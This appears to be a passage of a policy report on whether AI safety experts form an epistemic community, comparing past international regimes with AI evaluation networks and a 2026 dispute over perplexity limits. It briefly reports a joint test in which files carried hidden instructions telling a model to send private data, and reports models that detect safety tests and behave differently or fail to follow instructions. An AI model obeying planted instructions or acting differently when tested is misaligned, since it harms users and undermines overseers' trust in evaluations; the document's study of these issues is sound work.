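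The procedure gives technical argument unusual weight. Each draft passes through five stages, from a proposal to a final vote in which every country has one vote. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, and opposition counts only if a member gives a technical reason. The others can therefore outvote a member that objects only because its companies would lose money. Once a committee has settled a technical issue, members cannot reopen it unless they reject the whole draft at a later stage.

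Craig Murphy and JoAnne Yates, in their 2009 history of ISO, make the best case that standards can work without a hegemon. They describe a movement of engineers who believed that common standards served the public and built committees where producers, users and independent experts argued until they agreed. The standards were voluntary, but companies adopted them in enormous numbers. The IEC has survived two world wars and the end of British dominance, and no state has ever run it.

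Strong states were still involved. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) notes that one of the two bodies that merged to form ISO was a wartime committee set up by the United States, Britain and Canada. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have also had to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible, so a voluntary standard can now acquire legal force through a trade treaty. This requirement succeeded the code on technical barriers that Grieco counted as a failure in the 1980s.

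The engineers' success also depended on common interests. Almost everyone gains if a shipping container fits every ship, lorry and crane. Technical agreement achieves much less where changing is expensive. No international committee has managed to standardise household plugs and sockets, because a new design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually replacing every outlet in many countries. In 2004 American and European experts agreed on a common crash-test dummy for side impacts, but years later their regulators still required different ones, so carmakers had to test cars twice.

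### Technical reason against power

Mattli and Büthe's survey is the most systematic test of whether technical reasoning or state power decides these standards. Between September 2001 and May 2002, they surveyed standards managers and experts at companies in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. About 32% responded, giving 1,385 usable answers.

Two theories predict, for different reasons, that American and European companies should do about equally well in international standard-setting. Thomas Loya and John Boli argue that engineers look for the best solution to a technical problem, so a company's nationality shouldn't affect how well it does. Realists argue that standards favour strong states, and the United States and Europe were about equally strong.

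About 93% of European respondents thought standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52% of American respondents. American companies also reported more often than European ones that the first draft of a new standard differed from what they were already doing.

Mattli and Büthe explain this by how well national institutions fit international ones. A European country usually has one national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes on information early and presents a single national position. The United States has several hundred bodies that compete, sell their standards and treat information as a commercial asset. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a company can affect the content, 83% of European companies knew about a forthcoming standard, but fewer than 70% of American ones did. Both groups rated early involvement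 as the main reason for their successes. Few regularly asked their governments for help, and a company's size made no difference once the analysis took other factors into account.

In The Regulatory Review, they describe technical standard-setting as politics conducted in technical language, but they conclude that a state's influence in it does not simply follow from its wealth or strength. This counts against the simpler versions of both theories, that experts just found the best answer or that the United States could just impose its own. When developing countries such as India and Brazil wrote international standards into their regulations, American companies had to comply or lose those markets.

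The survey is a limited test of power because it measured how companies viewed the process, not whose specifications won. It also compared two equally strong economies, so it cannot show what happens when one state dominates, or when a rival such as China is determined to change the rules. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a later dissertation, finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive ISO's work, and that states can use standards to pursue technological sovereignty. Engineers may have had more freedom when fewer governments were paying attention.

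### What the cases have in common

| Case | Did the experts agree? | Did a powerful state back them? | Did states share an interest beforehand? | Did the rules last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediterranean pollution** | Largely | No hegemon | Partly | Yes, though they asked little |
| **Ozone** | On the main danger, but much was unsettled | Yes, the United States | Partly, but European producers stood to lose | Yes, and they became stricter |
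| **Missile defence** | Mostly, in the United States first | Yes, first one superpower and then both | In avoiding war, but at first not in limiting defences | For 30 years |
| **Bank capital** | On the danger, but at first not on the remedy | Yes, the United States and Britain | Partly | Yes, after major revisions |
| **Whaling moratorium** | No | The United States backed the rule | No | Yes, but several states evade it |
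| **Postwar money** | Yes, on monetary questions | Yes, the United States and Britain | Partly | Exchange-rate rules until the early 1970s |
| **Climate** | Yes | Only at times | Partly, but the costs fell unevenly | Reporting rules yes, binding limits mostly no |
| **Product standards** | Usually, after bargaining | No single state | Mostly yes | Yes |

No case in the table clearly combines expert agreement with an expensive rule that lasted without a powerful backer or prior common interest. The Mediterranean case comes closest, but its rules were fairly cheap. Product standards show that experts can succeed without a hegemon, but most participants in that field already wanted a common rule.

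The list is not a fair sample because scholars looked for epistemic communities where cooperation had occurred, which makes experts look more effective than they are. Suppose experts agree on 40 international problems and disagree on another 40, and lasting rules follow in 10 cases of each kind. Expert agreement then makes no difference. But a scholar who studied only the successes in which experts agreed would find 10 cases that seem to show their influence, and would miss the 30 in which experts agreed and no lasting rules followed.

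Cross complains that most later research has also consisted of single cases, usually about scientists. In one of these, Anthony Zito studied the European Union's policy on acid rain, openly choosing it as an easy test because the EU gives experts many ways to influence policy. Even there, Zito concluded that experts have more influence in the early stages of policymaking. Another study, from 1992, found that experts persuaded governments to include services in world trade talks and then lost influence once the idea had caught on. So we have more evidence from this research about how experts get a rule started than about how they keep it going.

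Expert consensus and power tend to occur together. Experts seek out powerful governments, and those governments fund the research, choose among the results and sometimes employ the researchers. To separate the effects of consensus and power, we have to look at rules that had one without the other. The whaling moratorium had American backing without the scientists' support, and it has survived with a lot of evasion. Climate scientists supported emissions limits, but American backing was unsteady and the limits have mostly failed to bind. This comparison favours the realists, but two cases can't settle the question, particularly when cutting emissions costs so much more than giving up whale meat.

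The low cost of compliance may explain more of these successes than either power or knowledge does. Rules lasted where they cost little to follow, as with product standards, or where a substitute made compliance cheaper, as with CFCs. If so, these rules might have lasted without the experts.

However, experts can make compliance easier. Research into substitutes made it easier to give up CFCs, and funding can also help. Haas describes the idea that environmental protection and economic development were compatible in the long term if rich countries paid for much of the pollution control in poor ones.

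### What the pattern implies for AI standards

Measurement standards for AI have the best prospects because they resemble product standards and the rules for counting emissions, which lasted without a hegemon. Switching to a new standard should also be easier than it is with plugs and sockets, because AI tests go out of date so quickly that few institutes have much invested in an old one. But as the crash-test dummy shows, regulators may keep their own measures even when experts agree on one. The agreement will matter more if several large markets write it into their rules, as India and Brazil did with product standards.

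For process standards, the Basel rules on bank capital are the better guide. A few states with important markets could agree on duties for developers, and others might then follow to keep their market access and reputation. This would need American or European power at first, but perhaps not hegemony. Outside review could also become established the way pollution control did in the Mediterranean, if governments hire people to carry it out and they object when a minister wants to drop it. The danger is that countries adopt the procedure without the substance, as those with small banking systems may have done with Basel.

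Nothing in these cases suggests that expert agreement alone could sustain an expensive limit on AI. The ozone limits had American support and substitutes for CFCs, and the ABM Treaty lasted only as long as both sides wanted it. Climate is the closer parallel in one respect, because governments would again have to limit a major source of income. A limit on AI would be more like the ozone case if developers could earn most of the same profit from systems that stayed below it. Experts could help a great deal by finding out whether such systems are possible, which may do more to support a limit than further proof that more powerful systems are dangerous.

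## Whether AI safety experts agree enough to form an epistemic community

Haas defines an epistemic community as a group of experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. The experts behind the missile-defence treaty disagreed about many things, but they shared the few beliefs their rules depended on. People can sign the same statement while expecting different dangers and trusting different evidence, so the many joint statements signed by AI safety researchers and evaluators don't show that they meet Haas's definition, even if they may make them look more united than the treaty experts were.

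It is also hard to say who belongs to the group. University scientists, lab employees, private evaluators and officials at government institutes all work on AI safety, and they answer to different employers. Many of the best-known experts live in North America or Britain, though Chinese safety research is growing.

### Shared values

The best evidence that experts share values across the main political divide comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior scientists from China and the West meet to discuss extreme risks. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings, in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024), and Shanghai (July 2025). Each produced a statement.

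The signatories include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Two of them are Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research group FAR.AI. Gardels writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, also attended the Venice meeting. The scientists there warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

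However, organisers choose whom to invite. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise them to pick people who are keen to work with others on safety. This improves the meeting, but it makes agreement among participants weak evidence of what experts who did not attend believe. Guest and colleagues also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants do, which may limit what they can say.

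Those ties to government could be an advantage. At the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957, Soviet participants were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Gardels nevertheless credits the conferences with helping to bring about several arms control agreements, including the ABM Treaty. In Haas's theory, experts gain influence through access to officials, so a scientist who can advise a minister may achieve more than one who speaks more freely but lacks that access.

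Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors give a less flattering account of the field's values. They studied its "epistemic culture", the practices through which its members form a community and produce knowledge, by examining web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They say people drawn to effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and the study of existential risk have merged into a single AI safety community. A student might read the community's books, find its forums, take its career advice and then join a company that builds language models.

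Ahmed and co-authors argue that moral convictions and claims to knowledge reinforce each other in the AI safety community. Money also helped the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through a fund, and the community survived when his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

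Ahmed and co-authors call this an epistemic community, but they use the term more loosely than Haas, requiring shared values and methods of producing knowledge but not a policy aim. Much of what they criticise is still what Haas's theory needs. A network with common values, whose members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, is well placed to influence governments. But agreement means less if the same few donors and books produced it, and outsiders have less reason to trust it. The IDAIS signatures partly answer this criticism, since scientists like Yao and Hinton made their reputations outside the movement.

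The shared values are also narrow. AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, mostly write papers with one another and have only fragile links to safety researchers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that counting any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Governments also define AI risks differently. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) notes that China defines them more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. An American evaluator and a Chinese official may both say they want "safe" AI, but the official may partly mean AI that does not criticise the government.

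### A shared policy aim

In Beijing, the IDAIS scientists went beyond expressing concern and proposed red lines ruling out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

In Venice the scientists added a programme for enforcing these red lines. An international body would bring together national safety authorities and ensure that states adopt minimum measures such as registering models. Developers would have to give their own governments a safety case, a structured argument that a system is very unlikely to cause harm. Stricter duties would apply once tests showed that a model was close to a red line, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually equal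 a third of spending on AI research and development. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) addresses these demands mainly to governments.

This is a fairly complete policy aim in Haas's sense, combining process standards with limits. But the Venice statement also calls for more scientific consensus on the risks and red lines. The scientists agreed that there should be limits before they agreed exactly where to set them. A ban on AI that deceives its creators, for example, needs a test that distinguishes deception from an ordinary mistake.

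Leaders of frontier labs share parts of this programme. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke about keeping AI under human control, and Microsoft's AI chief called for regulation the same week. Portfolio.hu's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed that safeguards should be tighter but wanted different measures, including binding laws, common technical standards and an international pact.

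Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes putting independent evaluators inside the labs, with roughly the access employees have, as in bank supervision. His plan includes a power to block unsafe models even if nobody has identified an immediate threat. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, because one company can break a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI puts more weight on standards that the labs share, and accepts that interpreting them will always take some judgement.

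The labs therefore largely agree on what a careful developer should do, but agree less on who should enforce this on other developers. A limit is a collaboration problem, so the choice of enforcer is a large part of the policy, whereas it would hardly matter in a coordination problem.

Governments may not share the experts' priorities. Before an international session on AI governance in the summer of 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, but governments alone ranked capacity-building first. Experts who want countries to adopt safety standards may also have to offer help with skills and infrastructure, much as rich countries paid for pollution control in poorer ones.

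### Shared causal beliefs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and more than 100 other experts, is the fullest statement of what AI safety experts believe about the risks. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain mandated the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

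Stephen Clare, the lead writer, told China Daily that the original idea was to build a shared evidence base, because there was little consensus on the technical realities. Governments had turned to experts because they did not understand the problem, which is the reason Haas would expect.

The report's backers included Britain, China and the EU. The United States declined to back it, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration along with China in 2023. The US refusal makes the experts' agreement less useful in the country with the most advanced labs, but it doesn't show that the experts disagreed.

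The report's firmest findings concern what AI can already do. Fattahi (2026), in a commentary also called *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights AI agents that reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions and the finding that 23% of the best biological AI tools could be misused. Models had also begun to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. The report describes current methods of managing these risks as improving but insufficient.

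They are much less certain about what comes next, leaving open whether progress will slow, continue or accelerate before 2030. They also describe wide disagreement among experts over how likely people are to lose control of AI. Eminent researchers disagree too. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence.

Experts find it easier to agree on what to study than on what outcomes to expect. In April 2025, researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. They divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. Researchers can want better monitoring whether they think loss of control is unlikely or expect it within a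 few years. The document is therefore good evidence that scientists from rival countries can work on the same problems, but weak evidence that they expect the same outcome.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more official status. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour (AP, 2026).

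The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection was not transparent. Secretary-General António Guterres said the members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The panel's two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both come from universities rather than frontier labs.

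The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven fields from AI science to human rights. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists the panel's main warnings: nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, evidence is accumulating that some already don't, and reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) adds the panel's warning that governments may lose the chance to act if they wait for clear evidence.

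Whether governments listen to the UN's AI panel will depend partly on how they see it. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that such bodies lose authority unless they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Most governments see the panel as legitimate, but the US government probably does not.

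These documents come from overlapping groups of people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, took part in IDAIS and helped to plan the Singapore meeting, as did Russell and Zhang. Cross would count this overlap as a source of cohesion, because the same people meet often and learn how to agree. But it also makes the four reports much weaker evidence that experts widely share a belief than four independent reports would be.

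The experts' agreement is mostly about mechanisms. They broadly accept that models can acquire dangerous abilities, that tests can miss them, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI. But they don't agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Being unable to rule one out is a good reason for testing and outside review, but a much weaker reason to give up a lead over a rival. In Gan's model of a pause, a government that puts the risk from a secret advance at 20% has reason to cheat, while one that puts it at 35% does not. AI safety experts can't currently tell a government which estimate is closer to the truth.

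### Shared tests of validity

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how far experts agree on measurement. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made it the main measure in OpenAI's proposal for limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December.

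Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next. The probability of both is 1/16, and the geometric mean is the square root of that, or 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so here it is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

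Labs usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they also call loss. The loss is 1.39 for the weaker model in this example and 0.69 for the better one. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

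Pachocki argues that ordinary tests go out of date quickly, whereas perplexity has tracked progress through many generations of models and would continue to do so if AI took over most of the research. Labs could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a set milestone in monitoring their models. Pachocki admits that labs use different data, that perplexity doesn't correspond to any useful task, that nobody knows how low it can go, and that it misses improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training.

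Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, focuses on that last weakness. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can make it far more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's own models illustrate this, and both Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, report them. The capability score in these figures comes from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

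| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had set a limit at 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would rather combine several measures: an index of abilities after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the labs would check the results.

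The way models split text into tokens can distort comparisons between labs. Suppose two models give the same eight-letter word a probability of 1/16. If one splits the word into two tokens, its perplexity per token is 4. If the other splits it into four, its perplexity per token is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple limit on perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

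Experts can correct for this by measuring the information a model needs for each byte of text, which in the example is half a bit for both models. Microsoft has already shown that two companies can use the same measure. As thezvi reports, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission and the same way of splitting text, and got 0.819. But the figures Pachocki published come from OpenAI's internal code, and other labs are unlikely to accept a competitor's private files as the permanent standard.

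Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and would pass any limit. An auditor would spot this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They still think a limit would be better than none if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because labs could amend it as problems appeared.

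Other measures also have defects. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. Nobody could have said with much confidence whether the model exceeded a limit of 24 hours. Computing power is easier to count, but Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit at that level would have missed most of them.

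The dispute is in some ways encouraging. Both companies published data they normally keep secret, and Kaplan tested Pachocki's idea against OpenAI's own results. Pachocki had already conceded the central weakness, and Larsen and colleagues, who work outside the labs, raised it too. Commercial interest may have influenced which measure each company preferred, but the arguments rest on evidence that a rival can examine, which is roughly how Haas expects experts to decide whether a claim holds up.

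However, they have not agreed on a measure that could support a limit. Similarly, the Network's evaluators have published open questions alongside their agreed practices. OpenAI wants to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations" and Kaplan does not reject loss data, so the two sides may settle on a combination. But someone would still have to decide how to weight the measures and what to do when one supports stopping and another supports continuing.

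### Does disagreement explain the experts' limited influence?

In *Existential Risk*, a student thesis at William & Mary, Daniel Kalish (2025) applies Haas's theory to AI safety by comparing the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. Kalish concludes that the AI safety community had many attributes of an epistemic community but gained no lasting influence in either country, because its aims conflicted with great-power competition. The Biden administration was receptive to safety regulation at first, but political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate followed. In China, experts took part in official institutions, and the state supported ethical principles for AI but put ideological conformity and national security first.

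If Kalish is right, more agreement among experts would not have helped much. The argument fits the American vote against the UN panel, which the American delegate justified partly by the need to keep authoritarian influence out of AI governance. But a comparison of two countries in the same rivalry can't show what would have happened without the rivalry. A change of party could explain much of the American reversal, and weak agreement on the size of the risk could explain why neither government felt compelled to act. The thesis also doesn't cover the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which is modest evidence against Kalish because it suggests rivalry leaves some room for process standards.

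### A judgement on each feature

| Feature | Do AI safety experts share it? | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | Mostly, on preventing catastrophe | How much weight to give present harms |
| **Causal beliefs** | Partly: they agree on how AI could cause harm | How likely and how soon a catastrophe is |
| **Tests of validity** | Partly: they accept similar evidence about a measure | Which measure should trigger a limit |
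| **Policy aim** | Mostly, on testing and outside review | Where limits should lie and who should enforce them |

By this measure, AI safety experts are close to an epistemic community for process standards. To support outside review, they only need to agree that developers can miss dangers and that independent testers sometimes find them. They can agree on that whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

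For standards that set limits on AI, AI safety experts are at best an emerging epistemic community. The arms control experts agreed that missile defences fuel an arms race, the claim on which their treaty depended. A limit on AI depends on how great the danger is and at what measured level it begins, and AI safety experts have not yet agreed on either.

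## The government evaluators' network after the United States changed course

The United States launched the Network in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The new administration soon removed "safety" from its institute's name and told the institute to protect American interests abroad. Yet the members kept meeting, and in July 2026 they published their first joint guidance. The Network is the closest thing in AI to a test of Haas's claim that cooperation built by experts can persist after shifts in power. The test is imperfect because the United States stayed in the Network, although its aims changed.

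### The founding and three joint tests

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany also signed, but the American secretaries of commerce and state announced in September that Kenya would take the last place in the Network, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which became the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three areas of work: the risks of AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and risk assessment.

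The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test that autumn. Each gave the same questions to the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The scores below, in per cent, come from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
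| **Britain** | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| **United States** | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore and the United States showed the model the same eight worked examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. By exchanging code and reading one another's transcripts, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much room it gave the model to reason.

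The teams deliberately varied their approach to the reading test. Singapore and Britain gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans wrote more detailed ones and had it reason step by step. If a regulator had required a score of 80, the same model would have passed under the American approach but failed under the British one. The members acknowledged that both tests were probably saturated, but the aim was to learn how to test together.

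Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025. It covered two open models and ten languages, for which the members produced 6,000 translated prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers found errors in the automated grading for several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi, for which models have less training data. Before the reviewers checked it, the grading had looked fairly consistent across languages.

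Britain also ran 13,000 cybersecurity prompts from a French test ten times each. This time the members had agreed on prompts and software in advance, so they had much less to reconcile than in the first exercise. The United States contributed only comments and analysis. But Trump had taken office only three weeks earlier, so the smaller role may not reflect the new policy.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States. But an American representative attended the Network's meeting in Vancouver that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

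Singapore led one half of the exercise, in which two models used simulated tools to attempt 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, a user asked for something harmless, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The model failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless request. Two other models and human reviewers graded the results in nine languages. Britain led the other half, on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

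By mid-2025, then, the members had shown that they could carry out fairly laborious joint work with little American help.

### New names and diverging budgets

The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that the centre would still test for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

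The technical work continued. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its position in government was much weaker. In April the White House removed a new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted it, but that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

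By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its task list, on NIST's page of the same name, is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". That month the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or mute the centre's findings, though others think it might gain money and attention.

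Britain's institute was the first to change its name. In February 2025 it went from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (AISI) and stopped working on bias and freedom of expression. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’* links the change to a British effort to stay close to Trump as he began a trade war with China and the EU. American power may therefore have influenced a second member's aims without any vote in the Network.

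But the British government kept funding AISI. It allotted £240 million in 2025, and the annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts it at $15 million, or about a sixth. On either estimate, Britain spends far more on government testing than the United States, even though most major AI developers are American and none are British.

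### What the members agreed in February 2026

CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, where they replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became coordinator. A British press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and mentions trust and adoption more than danger.

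In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement from the meeting and their other work, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

- decide what a test is for before designing or running it;
- describe the methods fully enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
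- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each test separately;
- explain the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them;
- give the uncertainty of each result, and test under realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these. The members left open five more revealing questions: how flexible report templates should be, what to test first when money is short, which details to keep secret, how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it, and whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm.

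By July, AISI reports, individual institutes had proposed answers to three of the five questions. Singapore's institute recommended testing whole systems in realistic settings and judging how they reach a result as well as the result itself. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous data and methods of breaking safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask which decision a test would inform, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if those find something. No institute had proposed answers to the other two questions, on risk models and report templates.

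### How to run a test under the July 2026 guide

The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how well a new model finds software flaws first decides the purpose of the evaluation, since comparing several models may need a different test from judging whether criminals could misuse a model. The evaluator then defines the ability precisely, including what the definition leaves out.

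The evaluator then surveys public tests and reads some of their questions. A suitable test is hard enough to separate the best models, has enough questions for a reliable result, and preferably has a human score for comparison. The evaluator should also consider whether to have a machine grade the answers because, as NAAIMES warns, automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score. Evaluators who do automate grading should check a sample of the grades against human judgement.

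The evaluator scores every model by the same rules but can use a different prompt for each. It can try several prompts first, as long as it tests them on questions that don't count toward the final score. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly with each of ten prompts. If the evaluator tries each prompt on 20 questions, and luck affects each trial independently, the best of the ten will score about 67% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 17 percentage points.

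To avoid this, the guide recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. As a starting point, an evaluator with 200 questions might explore with 4, adjust prompts and settings on 146, and keep 50 unseen for the final score.

The evaluator then does small trial runs before the full test. The evaluator keeps complete logs and records the model version, the company serving it and every setting. Without these records, nobody could later trace the cause of a discrepancy like the one between Singapore and the United States in 2024.

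Finally, the evaluator reads transcripts, particularly of failures and odd answers, to check for false results. The model may have found the solutions online or in a file left in the test environment. It may have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. The company serving the model may have supplied a degraded version, making the model look less capable than it is.

The guide is a sensible measurement standard, but it does not bind the members, the labs or even the evaluators it addresses. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still have no agreed way to tell whether a score means a model is too dangerous to release.

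### What survived the change in American policy

| | At the founding in 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leadership** | The United States as chair | Britain as coordinator |
| **Stated aim** | To advance AI safety | To improve measurement and support trusted adoption |
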